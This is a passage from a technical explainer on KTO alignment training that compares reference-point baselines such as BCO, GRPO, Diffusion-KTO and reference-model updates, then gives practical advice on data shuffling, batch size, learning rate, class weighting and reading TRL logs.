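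Jung and colleagues tested the baseline δ and the prompt weights separately and together on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with GPT-3.5-turbo's. The plain classifier with δ = 0 won 12.2% of the time. Adding δ raised this to 13.8%, adding the prompt weights raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. They say that neither part brings a significant improvement on its own.

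In the reported experiments, BCO also did better than KTO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO improved on the fine-tuned model by only about half as much as DPO, while the classifier with δ beat DPO with StableLM. But BCO uses log σ where KTO uses σ, a change that had a large effect in the Zephyr experiment, so these results don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

A more specific test varied how many prompts had both a desirable and an undesirable response. For the other prompts, the desirable responses all came from one group of tasks and the undesirable ones from another. When only a quarter of the prompts had both, KTO did worse than the fine-tuned starting model on the tasks that supplied the extra undesirable responses. BCO without the prompt weights also did worse, so changing the shared baseline was not enough to correct for this imbalance. Full BCO still improved on the starting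 model.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of DPO, list GRPO and a related method, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), among the reinforcement learning methods that do without a critic. A critic is a separate network that predicts how much reward to expect. Liu and colleagues describe dropping it as a way to save computation and memory. For a group of G responses to one prompt, GRPO gives response i the score

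A_i = (r_i − average of r_1, …, r_G) / standard deviation of r_1, …, r_G

RLOO subtracts the average of the other G − 1 rewards from each reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. GRPO gives the correct answers a score of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, while RLOO gives them 0.86 and −0.29. Adding the same amount to all eight rewards changes none of these scores, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels.

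The same subtraction works on log-ratios. At the optimum,

log-ratio of y_i − group's average log-ratio = (r_i − group's average reward)/β

because every response in the group has the same log Z(x). If the policy wrote the responses, the group's average log-ratio is also an unbiased estimate of KL(x), which is KTO's ideal z0. In the three-response example, suppose a group of four contains A, B and two copies of C. Their average log-ratio is 0.223, compared with a true divergence of 0.323. Subtracting it from C's log-ratio gives 0.750, exactly C's reward of 2 minus the group's average reward of 1.25.

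GRPO needs a reward for every response in the group. Averaging log-ratios needs only the responses, so a developer could estimate z0 this way and still collect one thumbs-up per prompt. Both methods require generating responses, which KTO was designed to avoid. Eight responses of 200 tokens each come to 1,600 tokens per prompt.

GRPO's results are weak evidence about the effect of its baseline alone, because online DPO did about as well as GRPO on mathematics in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, using a single rejected response instead of a group average.

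Jung and colleagues' formula for KTO's reference point also gives each prompt its own baseline, without generating new responses. It pairs each prompt with every other response in the batch, so a batch of eight needs 56 mismatched pairs instead of 8. All the pairs in each average share a prompt, so log Z(x) cancels if the average stays positive. But the average may well be negative, as with KTO's usual estimate, and clamping would then bring log Z(x) back. Their experiments don't test this formula because they used TRL's version of KTO, which uses one mismatched response per prompt.

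### Models without exact likelihoods

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. To find the exact probability of an image, we would have to add up every path of intermediate images that leads to it, which is impractical. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, avoided this by applying KTO to single steps. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, uses the log-ratio

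log π_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t) − log π_ref(x_(t−1)|x_t)

where x_t is the image at step t and x_(t−1) is the slightly cleaner image that follows. The reference point is the KL divergence of one step. Diffusion-KTO estimates it by averaging log-ratios over unrelated pairs of noisy and cleaner images in the batch and clamping the average at zero, so it keeps KTO's approach. By the derivation used for whole responses, each step has its own normalising constant, which depends on the prompt, the noisy image and the step. An average over the batch can't cancel all of these constants.

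Batch averaging and clamping limit the noise in this estimate, but Li and colleagues had only two images on each of four GPUs. They also set β to 5,000, far above the usual value for text. In the loss as written, an error of 0.001 nats in the reference point shifts the input to σ by 5, which can lower an example's gradient factor from 0.25 to 0.007. The estimate therefore has to be far more precise than in a language model with β = 0.1.

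Diffusion-KTO still worked well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-5 on about 238,000 desirable and 691,000 undesirable images. In a user study with 300 responses in total, people preferred its images to the original model's 75% of the time, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, the equivalent of DPO for images, 69% of the time. Diffusion-KTO also beat Diffusion-DPO on automatic measures of image quality, though only 53.2% of the time on one that checks how well an image matches its prompt. The comparison used the released Diffusion-DPO model, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

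For diffusion language models, Jindal and colleagues replace each log-probability with a lower bound. To estimate it for a response of L tokens, they mask l of them at random, add up the log-probabilities the model gives the masked tokens, and multiply the sum by L/l. Averaging over many random masks gives the bound. They then use the policy's bound minus the reference model's in place of the log-ratio, although a difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

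Jindal and colleagues use the average of these differences over matched responses in the batch as their baseline, which isn't meant to estimate the KL divergence. It takes no extra computation, whereas mismatched pairs would need more rounds of masking. They reduce noise mainly in the bounds themselves, by using four or eight masks per response, varying how many tokens each mask hides, and applying the same masks to both models so that some of the errors cancel.

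They also prove that, among baselines shared by a batch, the batch average minimises the variance that random masking adds to the scores. Adding any fixed number to the average gives the same variance, so the theorem doesn't determine what level the baseline should have. The reduction in variance is also small if masking errors are independent across examples. With Jindal and colleagues' batch size of eight, subtracting the average would then remove one eighth of the variance left by a zero baseline. The win-rate gains they measured probably came mostly from centring the scores where the loss is steep.

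### Updating the reference model

A developer can also leave z0 alone and change the reference model that both log-ratios depend on. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried this with DPO, IPO and KTO. Their soft update moves the reference model a little towards the policy after every training step:

new reference weights = α × policy weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights

Their hard update copies the policy into the reference model once every τ steps. They argue that DPO's loss flattens as training goes on, which makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probability of good responses, and that an update restores the slope. They derived this for DPO and IPO but relied on experiments for KTO:

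| KTO run | Frozen reference | Soft update, α = 0.8 | Hard update, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base, AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3 base, Arena-Hard | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, Arena-Hard | 26.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |

Both updates helped in every row, though some of the gains on the base model are within the margins of error. Results on Pythia models were more mixed. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model and τ = 512, GPT-4 preferred the updated version's summaries 50.8% of the time and standard KTO's 35.8%, with the rest ties. On dialogue, with the same setting, the updated version did slightly worse than standard KTO, at 35.8% to 37.8%.

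Updating the reference model also affects the baseline. Just after a hard update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so KL(x) is zero for every prompt and the correct reference point is exactly zero. Frequent updates should therefore make the choice of baseline less important. The drawback is that each update resets every example's gradient factor to 0.25, even for mislabelled examples that KTO had down-weighted.

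Hugging Face's KTO trainer has an option to update the reference model during training. This option doesn't work with reference scores computed in advance, since an update would make them out of date.

### The baselines compared

Extra cost in the table means anything beyond scoring the labelled response under the policy and the reference model.

| Method | What it subtracts | Extra cost | Cancels log Z(x)? |
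|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio of the rejected response | A second response and a preference label | Yes |
| KTO | Clamped average over mismatched pairs | Two more log-probabilities per example | No |
| APO-zero, unpaired | Zero | None | No |
| BCO | Midpoint of the desirable and undesirable averages | None for δ; a small classifier for the prompt weights | No |
| GRPO | Average reward of a group of responses to the prompt | Generating and scoring the group | Yes |
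| KTO with a same-prompt average (hypothetical) | Average log-ratio of the policy's responses to the prompt | Generating the responses | Yes |
| Diffusion-KTO | Clamped average over unrelated denoising steps | Scoring the unrelated steps | No |
| KTO for diffusion language models | Average over matched responses in the batch | None | No |

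## What must be set right when training with this baseline?

The learning rate affects a KTO run more than any other setting, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues. Mismatched pairs require neighbouring examples to have different prompts and each device to process several examples at a time. The loss curve can look normal even if either condition is not met, so developers need to check both before training.

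Suppose a company wants to use Hugging Face's TRL library to train on rated answers from a support chatbot, 1,000 with a thumbs-up and 10,000 with a thumbs-down.

### Preparing the data

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback needs almost no conversion. Each row contains a prompt, a response and a label that is true if the response is desirable and false if it is undesirable. If the feedback is a score, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold between good and bad and giving extreme scores more weight. TRL has only one weight per label, so a developer who wants a weight for each score has to change the loss.

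TRL splits each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable example. The dataset should in theory contain both labels, but Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully with only one. It advises a cautious learning rate when all the examples are undesirable. This makes sense because the loss then only lowers the probability of the given responses, with no examples of what the policy should write instead.

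Long examples can also make the labels unreliable. By default, TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response together and cuts off the rest. With a 900-token prompt and a 400-token response, the policy trains on only the first 124 tokens of the response, even though the user rated all of it. A mismatched pair may lose more of the same response if its new prompt is longer. The company should raise the limit or remove very long examples.

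### Neighbours with the same prompt

Suppose the four responses from the first illustrative microbatch came from two preference pairs, and the file lists them as preferred A, rejected A, preferred B, rejected B. Their log-ratios after their own prompts are 12, −9, 15 and −20. After the other prompt they are 3, −1, 4 and −2. Shifting the responses by one place now gives half the prompts one of their own answers:

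| How the pairs are formed | Log-ratios averaged | Average | z0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response after the other prompt | 3, −1, 4, −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift in the KTO paper | −9, 4, −20, 3 | −5.5 | 0 |
| Shift in TRL's 2025 code | −2, 12, −1, 15 | 6 | 6 |

The direction of the shift matters here, although it normally makes no difference on average. The paper's shift includes rejected answers in the estimate, while TRL's includes preferred answers. The error grows during training because the log-ratios of matched responses move further from zero.

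Hugging Face's 2025 code splits up any preference pairs and shifts the responses without shuffling the examples first. The 2026 documentation doesn't mention a shuffle either, and it warns that non-sequential sampling breaks the pairing. Developers should therefore shuffle the data themselves before passing it to the trainer.

They should also split preference pairs into single examples before shuffling. If they shuffle the pairs first, the trainer may later split them so that the two answers to each prompt are next to each other, or so that a long run of preferred answers is followed by a run of rejected ones. In the second case, neighbouring prompts would differ, but each microbatch would contain only one label. With the values above, a microbatch of two desirable responses would have a z0 of 3.5 and a microbatch of two undesirable ones would have a z0 of 0, whereas a mixed microbatch has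 a z0 of 1.

When we randomly shuffle single examples from preference pairs, we expect only about one prompt to receive the other answer from its own pair, however large the dataset is. Chat logs can produce more of these matches because many users ask the same thing. If 500 of the company's 11,000 prompts were identical, a shuffle would still give about 23 of them an answer to the same prompt. That is too few to matter much, and a short script can find and move them.

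Developers who write their own training loop face the same problem. In *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user's loop takes consecutive slices of the dataset and shifts the responses within each slice. Whether this produces real mismatches depends on the order of the dataset. If the final slice has only one example, the shift pairs that example's prompt with its own response.

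### Batch size and cost

KTO needs at least two examples per device to form a mismatched pair. Hugging Face recommends at least four per device and an effective batch size (the number of examples behind each update) of 16 to 128. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend an effective batch size of 8 to 128 and used 32 in their experiments. Hugging Face's TRL library defaults to eight examples per device and no gradient accumulation, which gives an effective batch size of 8 on a single GPU, half the minimum Hugging Face recommends.

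Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several microbatches before updating the policy, increases the effective batch size but doesn't improve the estimate of z0. The trainer calculates z0 separately for each microbatch and uses it to weight that microbatch's examples before adding their gradients to the total. Sixteen microbatches of two therefore give sixteen rough estimates of z0 instead of the single, more accurate one that a microbatch of 32 would give.

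Clamping the estimate at zero makes this worse. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40 nats. After clamping, z0 averages 11.3 nats with a batch of two examples and 2.8 nats with a batch of 32. Accumulating sixteen microbatches of two leaves the average at 11.3 nats, because negative estimates are set to zero before they can cancel positive ones.

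For an undesirable example whose log-ratio is zero, a z0 of 11.3 lowers the gradient factor from 0.25 to 0.18 with β = 0.1 and to 0.004 with β = 0.5. A z0 of 2.8 would lower it to 0.245 with β = 0.1 and 0.16 with β = 0.5.

Adding devices helps, because the 2025 code averages the estimates from all devices before clamping. Eight GPUs with four examples each therefore give a z0 based on 32 mismatched pairs.

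The mismatched pairs also add training time. Each one requires an extra forward pass, which computes the response's log-probability, through both the policy and the reference model. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of time, an example without a mismatched pair takes about four units, two for the two forward passes and two for the backward pass. The mismatched pair raises the total to about six units, or about 50% more.

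The extra passes need no gradients, so they increase training time more than memory use. Calculating the reference model's scores before training reduces the compute for each epoch (one pass through the data) from six units to four. The reference model then doesn't have to stay in memory, which may leave room for a larger microbatch.

### Learning rate and β

The KTO paper and TRL disagree most about the learning rate:

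| Setting | KTO paper | TRL in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5e-6 to start | 1e-6 by default; usually no higher when β is 0.1 |
| β | 0.1 by default; 0.01 to 0.5 depending on the model | 0.1 by default |
| Maximum gradient norm | 10 in the tuning runs | 1 by default |
| Weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

Hugging Face strongly recommends keeping the learning rate between 5e-7 and 5e-6 for any β, and training for more epochs rather than leaving this range when the dataset is small. The paper's starting rate of 5e-6 is at the top of this range and five times TRL's usual limit of 1e-6 for β = 0.1.

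Hugging Face recommends lowering the learning rate as β falls, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5e-6 for every model in their table, with β between 0.05 and 0.5. They say smaller models may need a lower rate.

Both sources use the AdamW optimiser, and Hugging Face's advice fits how it works. AdamW scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so lowering β barely shrinks the steps, even though it shrinks the gradients. But a lower β makes the loss level off later, so the policy can move further. AdamW's scaling also weakens one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' reasons for using a higher learning rate in KTO than in DPO. They argue that KTO needs a higher rate because its rewards, measured from the reference point, are smaller, but AdamW already compensates for gradients that are smaller throughout.

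For the chatbot, 1e-6 is the safer learning rate to start with, because a rate that is too low mostly wastes time, while one that is too high can damage the policy. The company can then try 2e-6 and 5e-6 on the same data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β of 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is already very good. They used 0.05 for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning and 0.25 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

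A higher β also makes an accurate estimate of z0 more important. An example's gradient factor falls to half its maximum at 17.6 nats from z0 when β is 0.1, but at only 3.5 nats when β is 0.5. A developer who raises β for a strong model should therefore use as large a microbatch as memory allows.

### Weighting 1,000 good answers against 10,000 bad ones

Without reweighting, the chatbot's undesirable examples would have ten times the total weight of its desirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing λ_D and λ_U so that

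1 ≤ (λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples) ≤ 3/2

With λ_U = 1, the fraction is 1,000λ_D / 10,000, so λ_D should be between 10 and 15. TRL's upper limit of 4:3 gives a range of 10 to 13.3. The company could instead keep λ_D at 1 and lower λ_U to between 0.067 and 0.1. Making both changes would overcorrect.

The limits come from experiments rather than a derivation. A weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best on unbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences, whichever label was rarer, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest a ratio below 1 when avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, as when preventing toxic text. For the chatbot, λ_D = 8 would give a ratio of 0.8.

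Weights don't ensure that every batch contains a desirable example. After a shuffle, about 47% of microbatches of eight would contain none, and neither would about 5% of effective batches of 32. Accumulating gradients to an effective batch size of 64 lowers the share of effective batches without a desirable example to about 0.2%.

The class weights also have no effect on z0. Ten in eleven of the responses in the mismatched pairs are undesirable, and training may make these responses less likely after any prompt. The average will therefore probably be negative in many microbatches, and z0 will then be zero.

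### Reading the logs

TRL logs the estimate of z0 as "kl" and the average implicit rewards of the two classes as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected". The rewards are multiplied by β and the KL estimate isn't, so the rewards have to be divided by β before the two are compared. For example, if β is 0.1, kl is 5 and the chosen reward is 0.8, the average desirable response has a log-ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is 3 nats above the reference point, even though 0.8 is less than 5.

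Before the first update, every log-ratio should be zero, so kl and both rewards should be zero too. The loss should be 0.5 if both weights are 1, or about 0.91 for the chatbot with λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1. A clearly different value suggests that the reference model differs from the starting policy, or that the weights are wrong.

Ideally, the reward of undesirable responses falls while that of desirable ones rises or stays flat. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a flat curve for desirable responses can be normal if the reference model has already been fine-tuned, since such a model may be hard to improve. Each logged point averages over different examples, so small movements may only reflect differences between those examples. TRL reads the data in a fixed order, so a developer can compare the same stretch of examples in successive epochs.

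If the KL is stuck at zero and both rewards are also near zero, the policy has hardly moved, and a higher learning rate may help. If the KL is stuck at zero but the rewards are separating, the mismatched average is probably negative and the trainer is clamping it to zero. We would expect this for the chatbot, or after supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses. The developer can check by logging the average before clamping. If it stays below zero throughout, the mismatched pairs add training time without changing the loss, and the company can switch to z0 = 0.

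If kl is noisy, small microbatches are the most likely cause, especially when responses vary a lot in length. More examples per device or more devices will reduce the noise, but gradient accumulation won't. At β = 0.1, swings of a few nats hardly matter. If kl instead rises steadily along with the rewards of desirable responses, the developer should check whether neighbouring examples share a prompt. With TRL's 2025 shift and the file order in the earlier example, about half of the "mismatched" log-ratios come from preferred answers paired with their own prompts.

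Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute falling rewards on both good and bad responses to a learning rate that is too high, so the developer should lower it first. If that doesn't help, the weight on undesirable examples may be too high, or the good and bad responses may be so similar that pushing one down also lowers the other.

As with DPO, the reward margin can rise while both rewards fall, although Hugging Face describes a rising margin as a sign that the model is improving. Developers should therefore check the two reward curves separately and read some of the policy's answers.

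### Choosing between DPO, KTO and z0 = 0

DPO is the better first choice when the preference pairs have clear differences and consistent labels, which matches Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice on clean data. If annotators often contradict each other, KTO is worth testing on the same pairs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

KTO is the natural choice for single labels like the chatbot's. It may also suit a developer who wants to skip supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face's older documentation says that a good enough base model may not need this step before KTO, whereas DPO always requires it. The KTO paper supports this only for larger models. In Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone was competitive with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO.

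Setting z0 to zero is sensible when the reference model was fine-tuned on the desirable responses, when only one example fits on each device, or when the average before clamping stays negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider estimating z0 necessary without such fine-tuning, though their ablation supports this only weakly.

In TRL, the loss type "apo_zero_unpaired" sets z0 to zero. Hugging Face recommends it when the desirable responses are better than what the model would normally write. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a different condition, and a model already fine-tuned on the desirable responses may write equally good ones, so it would not meet Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's condition matters for ordinary KTO too, because the loss raises the probability of desirable responses whatever the value of z0. If the chatbot already writes better answers than the 1,000 that users liked, the company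 should collect new labels on its current answers before training with either loss.
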